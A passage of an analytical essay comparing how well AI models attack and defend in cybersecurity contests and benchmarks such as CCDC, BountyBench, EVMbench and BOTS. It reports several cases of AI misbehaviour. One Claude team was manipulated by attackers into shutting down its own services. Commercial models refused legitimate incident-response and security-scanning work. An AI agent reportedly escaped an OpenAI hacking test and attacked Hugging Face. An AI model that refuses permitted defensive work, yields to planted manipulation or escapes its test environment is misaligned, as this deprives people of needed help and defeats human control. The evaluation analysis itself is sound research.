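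The conditions differed too. In the CCDC qualifier, the attackers attacked Claude less aggressively than they attacked the human teams. At the regional final, the students had to defend physical equipment such as security cameras, and Claude did not. But Claude also had a disadvantage in the qualifier, because Anthropic's staff had accidentally given it an outdated tool. The length of a contest also affects placings. In the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in 4th place, then solved only two more in two days. The defensive contests lasted 8 and 16 hours, so Claude's lower placings there may partly reflect trouble with long tasks rather than with defence. Anthropic does not say which version of Claude competed in each contest, and it released new versions during those months.

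Claude's failures are more informative than its placings. One server at the regional final played an aquarium animation whenever anyone logged in. The fish, drawn in text, filled Claude's working memory, and the summary it passed to a fresh copy of itself left out its goal. A person could have stopped the animation by pressing Control+C, an Anthropic researcher told the news site Axios in *Exclusive: Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025).

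In a qualifying round, Claude stopped working and began writing philosophical notes on security. In them it wrote "Inaccessibility is the highest form of defense" and listed a website as down and a shop's tills as unusable. Anthropic says it does not fully understand this behaviour.

### Claude on both sides in 2026

At the CCDC western regional in March 2026, both attackers and defenders used Claude. Anthropic entered a blue team of 30 to 40 Claude agents, and some of the human attackers also directed Claude agents. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (Qweary, 2026) is the fullest account, but it was written by one of those attackers, who built the attacking tool and is therefore not neutral.

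The AI team finished fifth of nine. It kept fewer services running than most of the student teams and lost more points to attackers. Its rank partly reflects its work on the business tasks that CCDC also sets. Qweary believes that the AI team submitted more answers to these than all the other teams combined, although the organisers rejected over half of its answers as nonsensical, invented or incomplete.

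The attackers also sent the AI team a message suggesting that some of the files and services it trusted were not its own. After another attacker knocked out its router, the team began to restore its services, then started shutting them down again, apparently to look for implants. Qweary infers from the timing that the message prompted the shutdowns. If so, a failure to resist manipulation became a failure to keep services available. Either weakness alone would have lost the team points.

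Ten student teams and a Claude team met at the national final in April. UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* describes the students as administrators of a simulated commercial network, working to keep its systems running. Claude came seventh of 11, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Two security veterans attacked Claude's team using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They gave their agents particular tasks and tried to catch serious mistakes, while the defending agents, as many as 32 of them, worked with little human help. If the attackers did better, the veterans' help may explain it, so even a match of Claude against Claude does not compare the model's skill as an attacker with its skill as a defender.

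Even the defenders' placings at the final were not quite comparable. In *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (2026), Qweary explains that each blue team faced its own group of two to four attackers, so a team's score depended partly on which attackers it drew. The winner, Dakota State University, also had to do well in more than security. Its announcement, *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026), mentions technical defence, service continuity and business scenarios.

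Comparisons with people are becoming harder to interpret because the people now use AI too. Anthropic gave student teams at the 2026 regional $100 each to spend on Claude. In a Hack The Box contest the same year, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026). Claude's move from sixth of nine at the western regional in 2025 to fifth of nine in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about whether it became a better defender.

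Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Cybersecurity AI*, call Jeopardy contests a solved game for well-built agents and want organisers to switch to attack-and-defence. "Solved" is too strong, since Help Net Security reports that a human team finished all 36 challenges at a Hack The Box contest in November 2025, while the best AI team finished 32. But using contests with both roles makes sense for comparing a model's attack with its defence, though such contests may be getting harder to find. Hack The Box closed Battlegrounds in June 2025, which limited Balassone and colleagues to 23 matches, and Shellphish's *iCTF 2026 Slides* show that iCTF, a student contest with a long attack-and-defence tradition, has used the Jeopardy format since 2023.

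Researchers who build their own contests will need to take care with the harness. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that matching the harness to the model could change results in attack-and-defence contests by a factor of up to 2.6, which is larger than the gap between attack and defence in any row of the Claude Sonnet 4 results.

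## Finding, exploiting and patching the same software flaws

Benchmarks built from known software flaws let researchers compare an agent's attacks and repairs flaw by flaw, with no opponent affecting the results. They collect flaws that people have already found and fixed, give an agent a fresh copy of the flawed program, and have it attack the flaw in one session and repair it in another. In a live contest, a defender's result depends partly on the opposing attacker, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which flaw each side was working on.

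This makes them the cleanest comparison between attack and defence, although they cover only one part of defence, which is finding and repairing flaws.

### Three jobs, scored by running code

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) covers 40 flaws from 25 open-source systems. Each flaw had earned someone a "bug bounty", a reward of between $10 and $30,485 for reporting or fixing it. Each agent had up to three attempts at each of three jobs.

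In *detect*, the agent must find a flaw in the program without any hints and write an attack that exploits it. A scoring program counts the attack as successful if it works on the flawed version but fails on at least one repaired version, which shows that the attack relied on a flaw the repair removed. It also counts an attack that does obvious damage, such as taking the server down.

In the *exploit* task, the agent gets a report describing the flaw and a check that defines what the attack must achieve. The attack has to pass the check on the flawed version and fail it on the repaired one.

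In *patch*, the agent gets a description of the flaw and changes the code to remove it. The scoring program then checks that the researchers' own attack fails and that the system's tests still pass.

In BountyBench, Detect is an attack task despite its defensive-sounding name, and it is much harder than Exploit because the agent gets so little information. One agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 2 of the 40 tasks with no hint, 4 when told the general category of the flaw, 7 when also given the title of the report, and 27 with the whole report.

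### Eight agents in three roles

Zhang and colleagues tested eight agents, built from six models from early 2025. Three agents used a commercial programming harness, either Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. The other five used a harness the researchers wrote. In the table, rank 1 is the best, tied agents share the average of their ranks, and d is the difference between an agent's exploit and patch ranks.

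| Harness and model | Detect | Exploit | Patch | Exploit rank | Patch rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Codex CLI, o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% | 4 | 1.5 | 6.25 |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 5% | 32.5% | 90% | 8 | 1.5 | 42.25 |
| Custom, o3 | 0% | 37.5% | 35% | 6.5 | 8 | 2.25 |
| Custom, GPT-4.1 | 0% | 55% | 50% | 3 | 5.5 | 6.25 |
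| Custom, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40% | 45% | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Custom, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 67.5% | 60% | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Custom, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50% | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1 |

The best agent depends on the task. Codex CLI with o3 is best at detecting flaws, the custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is best at exploiting them, and the two Codex agents tie for first at patching them.

The squared rank differences add up to 72, so the rank correlation between exploiting and patching is ρ = 1 − (6 × 72)/(8 × 63) = 0.14, or 0.13 with a small correction for ties. Taken at face value, this means an agent's exploit score barely predicts its patch score. But with only eight agents, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8. One agent, Codex CLI with o4-mini, accounts for more than half of the 72 because it was the worst exploiter and tied for best patcher. Without it, the correlation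 is 0.63.

That agent's exploit score may be low partly because it refused 11% of the time on safety grounds. Codex CLI with o3 refused 14% of the time on the same grounds, while the other agents almost never refused. Allowing three attempts per task should have limited the effect, but each refusal still used up an attempt.

The o3 figure is doubtful too. The main results give Codex CLI with o3 an exploit score of 47.5% (19 flaws), but the flaw-by-flaw results list 24 successes (60%). Using 60% raises the correlation to 0.26. Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much the scores would vary with a different selection of flaws, and found that no agent's lead in exploiting was statistically significant, so the exploit ranks are uncertain.

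Detect scores correlate much more strongly with patch scores, at 0.88. I would not rely much on this, because the agents detected the flaw in only 13 of 320 agent-and-flaw pairs, so one or two lucky finds could change the agents' ranking.

### The harness changes one score more than the other

Two models appear in the table twice, once with the custom harness and once with another, which helps separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Moving o3 from the custom harness to Codex CLI raised its patch score from 35% to 90%, but its exploit score only from 37.5% to 47.5% (or 60%). Moving Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Code raised its patch score from 60% to 87.5% but lowered its exploit score from 67.5% to 57.5%.

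Zhang and colleagues attribute the commercial harnesses' better patching to their editing tools. Codex CLI, for instance, checks that a change is valid before applying it, while the custom agents had to edit files with ordinary typed commands. This is plausible, but the custom agents could also call the model only 50 times and give it only about 8,000 tokens (pieces of words) of input at a time. The commercial harnesses had no such limits, which may explain part of the difference in patching.

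Mixing harnesses hides any link between the models' skills, because a good programming harness moves an agent up the patch ranking but not the exploit ranking. Among the five agents with the custom harness, the correlation is 0.71. With so few agents, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 20% of the time. Still, the results suggest a link only when the harness is held constant.

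The correlation also depends on which tests a patch must pass. Across all eight agents, 261 patches stopped the attack, but 58 broke something else and scored nothing, much as patching reduced teams' availability in the live contests. The custom agent with GPT-4.1 stopped 34 of the 40 attacks but got credit for only 20. If stopping the attack were enough, the correlation among the five custom agents would be 0.95 instead of 0.71. Knowing how an attack works may help an agent block it more than it helps the agent preserve the rest of the program, though this is again a guess from five agents.

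### Do agents repair the flaws they can exploit?

The next table uses the flaw-by-flaw results to answer this directly. For each agent, it gives the share of flaws patched among those the agent exploited and among those it didn't. It uses the 24 exploits listed for Codex CLI with o3.

| Harness and model | Patched, among flaws it exploited | Patched, among flaws it did not exploit |
|---|---|---|
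| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 of 23 (83%) | 16 of 17 (94%) |
| Codex CLI, o3 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 11 of 13 (85%) | 25 of 27 (93%) |
| Custom, o3 | 5 of 15 (33%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| Custom, GPT-4.1 | 12 of 22 (55%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Custom, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 16 (63%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Custom, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 of 27 (70%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |
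| Custom, DeepSeek-R1 | 7 of 15 (47%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| All agents | 105 of 155 (68%) | 98 of 165 (59%) |

Four agents were better at patching the flaws they had exploited than the ones they hadn't, and four were worse. If exploiting and patching were unrelated, we would expect about 101 cases, given the agents' totals, in which an agent exploited and patched the same flaw. There were 105, so there is little sign of a connection.

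The agents in the commercial harnesses patched nearly every flaw, so their results could hardly have shown a link between exploiting a flaw and patching it. The custom agents patched fewer, which made a link easier to detect. They patched 56% of the flaws they had exploited and 41% of those they hadn't. They did both in 53 cases, compared with about 47 expected if the two were unrelated. Chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The true probability is probably higher, because all five agents worked on the same flaws and their results are not independent.

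Some flaws are easy to patch but hard to exploit, and others are the reverse. All eight agents patched a flaw in parse-url, a library for reading web addresses, but none exploited it. Six agents exploited a flaw in vLLM, a program for running language models, but only one repaired it properly. Another six wrote patches that stopped the attack but failed the tests. Across all 40 flaws, the correlation between the number of agents that exploited a flaw and the number that patched it is only 0.10.

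An agent that can exploit a flaw is not much more likely to be able to patch it, although agents' overall scores on exploiting and patching could still be more strongly correlated.

### The same jobs on smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and controls money, so a flaw in one can let a thief take the money instantly and irreversibly. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, a benchmark built on such flaws. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) counts 117 flaws from 40 security audits, though reports from the launch give 120.

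EVMbench also has detect, patch and exploit tasks, but its rules differ from BountyBench's. In the detect task, an agent writes an audit report, and another model judges whether the report identifies the flaws that human auditors found. This doesn't require an attack, so it is closer to a defender's job than BountyBench's detect task. In the patch task, the agent has to find the flaw before repairing it. In the exploit task, the agent has to drain money from contracts on a private blockchain, and a scoring program replays its transactions and checks the balances.

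GPT-5.3-Codex led in exploiting, with 71% in OpenAI's figures. It patched 41.5%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, while Claude Opus 4.6 led in detecting with 45.6%, so here too the leader changed between tasks. The announcement and the press coverage give a patch score only for GPT-5.3-Codex, and a correlation between exploiting and patching needs scores from more than one agent. The patch and exploit tasks also use smaller subsets of the flaws than the detect task, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts*, so average scores do not compare the roles on the same flaws.

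More data are available for detecting and exploiting. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reran the benchmark in March 2026 with more agents but without patching. It tested 15 configurations on both tasks, but many were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. The table averages these into one row per model and lists the harness, which also varied.

| Model and harness | Detect | Exploit | Detect rank | Exploit rank | d² |
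|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 29.2% | 61.1% | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 47.5% | 58.3% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, OpenCode | 16.7% | 45.8% | 8 | 3 | 25 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex CLI | 24.2% | 44.7% | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 30.8% | 36.1% | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 26.7% | 29.2% | 5.5 | 6 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2, Codex CLI | 26.7% | 26.7% | 5.5 | 7 | 2.25 |
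| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenCode | 36.3% | 26.4% | 2 | 8 | 36 |

The squared rank differences add up to 86.5, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 86.5)/(8 × 63) = −0.03, or −0.04 corrected for ties. Treating all 15 configurations as separate agents gives a sum of 663 and ρ = 1 − (6 × 663)/(15 × 224) = −0.18, or −0.19 corrected. Peng and colleagues conclude that a model's rank on one task does not predict its performance on the other, and recommend using different models for different stages of an audit.

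The scores look too noisy to show whether a model's skill as an attacker predicts its skill as a defender. Most configurations ran only once, and the exploit task covers 24 flaws. GPT-5.2's exploit score was 37.5% at the lowest reasoning effort, then 16.7%, 23.6% and 29.2% as effort increased. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model overthinks simple attacks, but that would not explain why its score rises again at higher effort. GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 41% and 50% in their runs and 71% in OpenAI's, although both used Codex CLI. Swings of 20 points or more could hide even a strong link between the two skills.

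The harness adds some uncertainty, but apparently less than in BountyBench. Peng and colleagues ran three models in their makers' own harnesses and in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. OpenCode gave the higher detect score in five of six comparisons, by 1.7 to 5 points. They didn't make the same comparison for exploiting, so the results don't show whether a harness helps one role more than the other. The four Claude models all used Claude Code, and their correlation is 0.4, but four models are too few for that to mean much.

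The answer key also has problems. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the benchmark and found that at least four flaws labelled highly severe are not exploitable in practice. An auditor that correctly left these out of its report would lose points.

### Why the gap between attack and defence changes direction

In BountyBench, commercial harnesses were far better at patching than at exploiting. Codex CLI with o3, for example, scored 90% on patching and 47.5% on exploiting. In EVMbench, GPT-5.3-Codex was far better at exploiting, scoring 71% against 41.5% for patching. Read separately, the two results would lead to opposite conclusions about whether models favour defenders.

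Much of this probably comes from what each benchmark tells the agent. BountyBench describes the flaw to the patching agent, while EVMbench makes the agent search for it. When EVMbench gave GPT-5.2 a hint naming the broken mechanism, the model patched 90.2% of the flaws, about the same share as BountyBench's best agents. Hints also helped attackers, raising one agent's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%.

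The tasks also differ in how easily an agent can tell when it has finished. OpenAI points out that an exploiting agent has an explicit goal, to keep going until the money is gone. Auditing agents have no such signal, and some stopped after finding one flaw. A patching agent can see whether the program still runs, but a hidden test may fail on a function the agent didn't check.

EVMbench gives an attacker credit for draining part of the money, but a BountyBench patch that passes all but one test gets none. Partial credit affects the ranking on EVMbench, where Gemini 3 Pro outscored GPT-5.3-Codex at high reasoning effort, 45.8% to 41.4%, even though it fully solved 5 of the 16 exploit tasks and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 7. EVMbench's detect task doesn't penalize false alarms, so an agent can improve its score by reporting anything that looks suspicious, though a human team would have to investigate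 every report.

On real thefts the gap reversed again, and agents did better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Peng and colleagues collected 22 thefts that took place after the models' release, so no model could have seen them in training. The best agent found the flaw in 65% of the cases it completed. The five agents tested as attackers made 110 attempts of up to six hours each, and none achieved a profitable theft. Because all five scored zero, there is no attack ranking to compare with the detection ranking. The detection ranking also differed from the one for the audit flaws. Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools fell from second place to last of the eight agents tested.

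### When the attacker's findings go to the defender

Benchmarks separate the two roles to score each one, but a security team would normally tell its defenders what its attackers learn. In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on a pharmacy management web application with ten known flaws. An attacking agent probed the application and reported what it found, including the faulty code and the cause. A defending agent used the report to repair the code, and the attacker then tried again, for up to five rounds. Both agents ran on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, in different harnesses and without further training.

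The defence rate reached 80% by the third round and 90% by the fifth, with no loss of service. In a comparison system, where agents cooperated without this attack-and-repair cycle, the repairs disrupted the service in up to 60% of cases. Huang and colleagues credit the attacker's reports, which the defender could use to find where to make a small change instead of making large, destructive ones. This fits the effect of hints in EVMbench. But the comparison system also differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reports.

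In the 90% figure, a flaw counts as defended if the attack on it fails and the service still works, whether or not a repair is the reason. The attacker had found only seven successful exploits by the end, so it had never exploited at least two of the nine defended flaws. The defender may have repaired those flaws before the attacker could exploit them, or they may have been too difficult for this attacker.

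In a second experiment, one agent tried to talk a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and another wrote new filtering rules after each success. The filter blocked none of the attacks at first and 45% by the fourth round, while rarely blocking harmless requests. The average number of turns the attacker needed to succeed rose from 1.5 to about 11. The defence here was resistance to manipulation, and the defender again used the attacker's successes to improve.

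Each code-repair run in *RvB* used one model for both roles, so the paper provides no correlation between attack skill and defence skill. It does suggest that a good attacker can help a defence by supplying information the repairer lacks, and the attacker and repairer need not be the same model. An obvious next experiment would keep the repairing model fixed and vary the attacker, to see how much of the improvement depends on the attacker's skill.

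## Strong hackers that miss intruders in the logs: the Cyber Defense Benchmark

Repairing a flaw does not remove an intruder who has already used it to get in, or one who logged in with a stolen password. Security teams look for intruders in their logs, the records that computers keep of logins, running programs and network connections. They usually start from an alert, a software warning about something specific. Threat hunting starts without an alert. The team assumes that an intruder may have gone undetected, works out what traces that person would have left, and searches the logs for those traces.

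In April 2026, Simbian, a California company that sells AI agents to security teams, released a test of how well models find intruders in logs. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026), co-written by Simbian's chief executive, Kumar, uses 106 recorded attack procedures from an existing collection of Windows logs. A simulator combines the procedures into longer campaigns, shifts their times and disguises names, so that a model cannot recognise a recording from its training data. In each episode, the model gets a database of 75,000 to 135,000 log records, with no hints about where to look. It must query the database to find the malicious events and submit their exact times.

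The main score is recall, the share of malicious events that the model finds. To pass, a model needs at least 50% recall on every tactic the test covers from the ATT&CK catalogue. Chona and colleagues call this the minimum for letting a model work unsupervised.

The Cyber Defense Benchmark tested five models on 26 campaigns, and none passed. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of the malicious events on average. It reached 50% on 5 of 13 tactics, while the other four (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) did not reach 50% on any. No model found every malicious event in any run.

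### How 3.8% became 46%

Simbian's press release a few days later covers eleven models and reports that Opus 4.6 detected 46% of the attack evidence per tactic. The number of runs and the measure both changed.

According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, the larger test had more than 880 runs, about 80 per model, each limited to 50 queries. Opus 4.6 found 4.49% of the events. The small rise from 3.8% is probably due to the extra runs. The table also includes a figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro from Jacobs (2026), *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks*.

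| Model | Malicious events found | Average coverage per tactic | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.49% | 46% | $17.98 |
| GPT-5 | 2.24% | 17% | $1.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 2% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.44% | – | $0.19 |

The press release and the trade coverage say that the other seven models all failed, but don't give their individual scores. MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* lists DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 among them. Opus 4.6 therefore beat its successor, which suggests that the newest model is not always the best at finding intruders.

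The 46% is recall averaged over tactics, and it can be much higher than the share of all events found if a few tactics produce most of the events. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 events from one tactic and 10 from another, and a model flags 10 of the first and 9 of the second. Its recall is 1% on the first tactic and 90% on the second, which averages 45.5%, but it found only 19 of 1,010 events, or 1.9%.

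Neither number fully measures what a security team needs to know. The pass mark applies to each tactic separately, so the 46% doesn't show how close the model came to passing. Jacobs reports that Opus 4.6 ranged from 63% on one tactic to 25% on Collection, the gathering of data to steal. The 4.49% may understate a model's usefulness, because a team doesn't need every trace to learn that it has an intruder, and one correct flag may be enough to start an investigation.

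Chona and colleagues derived the benchmark's answer key from Sigma rules, which describe suspicious log patterns in a standard format. A plain program running the same rules would presumably find most of the labelled events at almost no cost. The benchmark therefore shows that models hunt badly on their own, but not that a company using a model alongside its ordinary detection rules would miss 95% of an attack.

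### Does skill in attack come with failure in defence?

Kumar draws a much broader conclusion. "The same models that excel at offense fail miserably at defense," he told MSSP Alert.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a 93% score on Cybench for Opus 4.6, which is the obvious comparison for the hunting result. Cybench's challenges come from four professional contests and cover fields such as cryptography, web attacks and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). A model that finds the flag gets full credit, however many mistakes it made on the way.

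Cybench and the hunting test use different units, so the 89-point gap between 93% and 3.8% doesn't measure a difference in skill. If the hunting test were scored like Cybench, with credit only for a complete solution, every model would get zero, since no run found every event. If it gave full credit for finding one malicious event, the scores would be higher, perhaps much higher. The Cybench score also varies between evaluations, and Opus 4.6 solved only 73% of the challenges in Alias Robotics' tests.

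Kumar's own comparison is weaker still, because it uses two different models. He contrasts Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos Preview attacks better than most people with the 4.49% that Opus 4.6 scored in defence. The published accounts of the benchmark do not name Mythos among the models tested.

Simbian's explanation for the gap is more persuasive: a hunter isn't told how many malicious events there are, so it has no signal for when to stop. OpenAI gives a similar explanation for the agents that stopped early on EVMbench. Jacobs reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often ended their searches early because they judged them complete. Opus 4.6 found twice as many events as GPT-5 but cost 17 times as much per run, so it is hard to tell how much of its lead comes from skill and how much from persistence.

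Explaining why all models score low in defence would account for the level gap, but it wouldn't show whether the best attackers make the best hunters. Attack scores might have predicted the order in the table, which seems plausible with a large, expensive model at the top and a small, cheap one at the bottom. But few of these models have attack scores from a shared test. In Peng and colleagues' rerun of EVMbench, Opus 4.6 exploited more flaws than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which matches their order as hunters, but the order of two models would match by chance half the time.

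Simbian also has a commercial interest, since it sells agents for threat hunting and alert monitoring. It argues in the press release that models need a sophisticated harness, which it supplies. The company claims "95% accuracy" for its own work in customers' systems, but that figure can't be compared with a recall of 4.49%. If 95 of every 100 alerts are harmless, a program that dismisses every alert is 95% accurate but has a recall of zero.

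### Fifteen models as hackers and investigators

A much better test of the claim would run many models as both attackers and defenders in one harness. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) did this, using Cybench for attack and Boss of the SOC (BOTS) for defence. (A SOC is a security operations centre, where a company's defenders watch for attacks.) The study changed only the tools between the two tests and gave each model three attempts at every task.

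The first version of BOTS, from 2017, contains the logs of a fictional company that suffers a website defacement and a ransomware attack. A model answers 31 questions about what happened, using a search tool for the logs and a few outside services, such as a register of website owners. The model earns points for correct answers and loses points for the hint it receives after each wrong one.

The table ranks the 15 models with meaningful attack scores. It leaves out Claude Fable 5, which refused every Cybench challenge. The three GPT-5.6 models refused many challenges in the first of their two runs, so the table uses the second.

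| Model | Cybench | BOTS | Attack rank | Defence rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 81.0% | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.2% | 78.8% | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 73.0% | 3 | 8.5 | 30.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 86.3% | 87.1% | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.5% | 77.9% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 76.5% | 67.2% | 6 | 12 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 93.9% | 7 | 1 | 36 |
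| GLM 5.2 | 73.5% | 68.2% | 8 | 11 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.6% | 71.2% | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 71.8% | 73.0% | 10 | 8.5 | 2.25 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% | 77.8% | 11 | 6 | 25 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 40.2% | 62.1% | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 35.9% | 41.6% | 13 | 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 29.1% | 75.2% | 14 | 7 | 49 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 25.6% | 38.4% | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 202.5, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 202.5)/(15 × 224) = 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9. Good attackers in this test tend to be good investigators, which is the opposite of what Kumar's slogan suggests. Two of the largest disagreements may be artefacts, because DeepSeek v4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini had less than half the other models' budget per Cybench challenge. Without those two models, the correlation is 0.75.

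Much of this link comes from the weak models at the bottom of both lists. Among the ten models that scored above 70% on Cybench, the correlation is only 0.45, and its confidence interval includes zero. GPT-5.5 ranks first in attack and third in investigation, while Opus 4.8 ranks seventh in attack and first in investigation.

Opus 4.8's attack rank also depends on how much the researchers let it spend. Kassianik and colleagues used completed runs to calculate what each model would have scored with a limit of $0.80 per task. In one run, Opus 4.8 would have solved 56% of the Cybench challenges under that limit, against 74% with the full budget. Its BOTS score would have dropped by less than 3 points. The researchers suggest that an attacker can use extra money to recover from false starts, whereas an investigator that has missed the crucial log field will mostly use it to run more searches.

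The BOTS questions and answers have been public for years, and some models appear to have memorised them. Given only the questions, with no logs or tools, GPT-5.5 scored 54.9% and Opus 4.8 scored 50.0%, but GPT-5.6 Terra scored only 18.4%. Part of the defence ranking may therefore reflect memorisation, and a new exercise could produce a different order.

### What a question or an alert is worth

Models scored between 38% and 94% on BOTS, while no model reached 5% on the Cyber Defense Benchmark. Newer models account for some of the difference, but the guidance in the BOTS questions probably accounts for more. An investigator who is asked which address an attacker used already knows that there was an attacker and that an address matters. For 23 of the 31 questions, Kassianik and colleagues also supplied the answers to earlier questions in the same case.

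Alerts seem to help almost as much. In *LEGION*, Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026) simulated companies whose logs contain hundreds of thousands of events, and hid 74 kinds of attack in those logs. They also planted harmless events that look suspicious, such as an employee logging in from abroad on an unfamiliar device. The agent starts with an alert that names, say, one employee who received a suspicious email, and must work out the rest.

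Agents recovered 82 to 88% of the attack's indicators, such as the internet addresses and domains the attacker used. Their precision, the share of reported indicators that belonged to the attack, was only 61 to 72%. In a real company, someone would have had to check the other third or so, which were innocent.

When Amouyal and colleagues tripled the number of events for one type of agent, its recall fell only from 88% to 86%, so the volume of logs is unlikely to explain the failures on Simbian's test. Scoring explains some of the difference, since in their test an agent gets full credit for naming an attacker's address once, while Simbian's requires every event in which the address appears. LEGION compares five ways of organising an agent, so its results show levels of performance but not which models rank highest. Legion Security, the company behind LEGION, works in the industry it is testing,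 as Simbian does.

Simbian itself found much the same in a separate test that starts from alerts, where leading models completed 61 to 67% of the tasks, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Simbian launches new security benchmark with AI SOC LLM Leaderboard*. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models "fail at defence". It also shows that a guided test may reveal little about how models rank, because a six-point spread leaves little room to separate good models from average ones.

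Other benchmarks guide the model in different ways. Much like BOTS, *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) gives the model questions to answer from linked security logs. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) introduces CyberTeam, which divides an investigation into 30 kinds of task and leads the model through them in a set order. According to the paper itself, strict procedures can make a model less flexible against new kinds of threat. High scores on such tests are encouraging for a team that already has procedures and alerts, but they don't show that the model could find an intruder nobody suspects.

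### When the defender is not allowed to look

A model can also fail as a defender because it refuses the work. In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models sorting through its security data helped detect the intrusion. The staff then wanted models to analyse the more than 17,000 attacker actions they had recorded.

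They first tried leading commercial models. The work required sending them many real attack commands and malicious programs, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender studying an attack from a person planning one. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work".

The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that this setup kept the stolen passwords in the records from leaving the company. According to the company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), GLM 5.2 also helped decipher most of the attacker's encrypted commands. The attacker turned out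 to be an AI agent that had escaped from an OpenAI test of hacking skill.

The episode is not evidence that GLM 5.2 is the better investigator, because nobody compared the models on those records with the filters switched off. On BOTS it scored 68.2%, well below Opus 4.8 (93.9%) and Fable 5 (88.4%). It is a capable attacker, though: the UK AI Security Institute found that it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Hugging Face probably used a weaker investigator because it was the one that didn't refuse the work. The company now advises defenders to have a model they can run themselves tested and ready before an incident.

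The problem also occurs outside emergencies. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter in a newsletter, reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a software team's security requests, including one to scan a program for weaknesses.

A defensive benchmark can easily miss this. On BOTS, Fable 5 triggered a refusal in only 5 of 93 attempts, and the GPT-5.6 models triggered none. Perhaps a filter is less likely to block questions about an old training exercise than thousands of fresh attack commands. Anyone relying on the BOTS scores in early July would have chosen a Claude model and found it unusable during the attack.

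Refusals distort attack scores even more. Fable 5 refused all 117 of its Cybench attempts and so scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and solved the other 11, for a score of 9.4%. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol scored 87.2%. Kassianik and colleagues caution that other things may have changed between the runs, and the BOTS scores of all three GPT-5.6 models fell by 12 to 15 points. But all of Sol's failures in the first run were refusals, so its 9.4% did not measure its skill.

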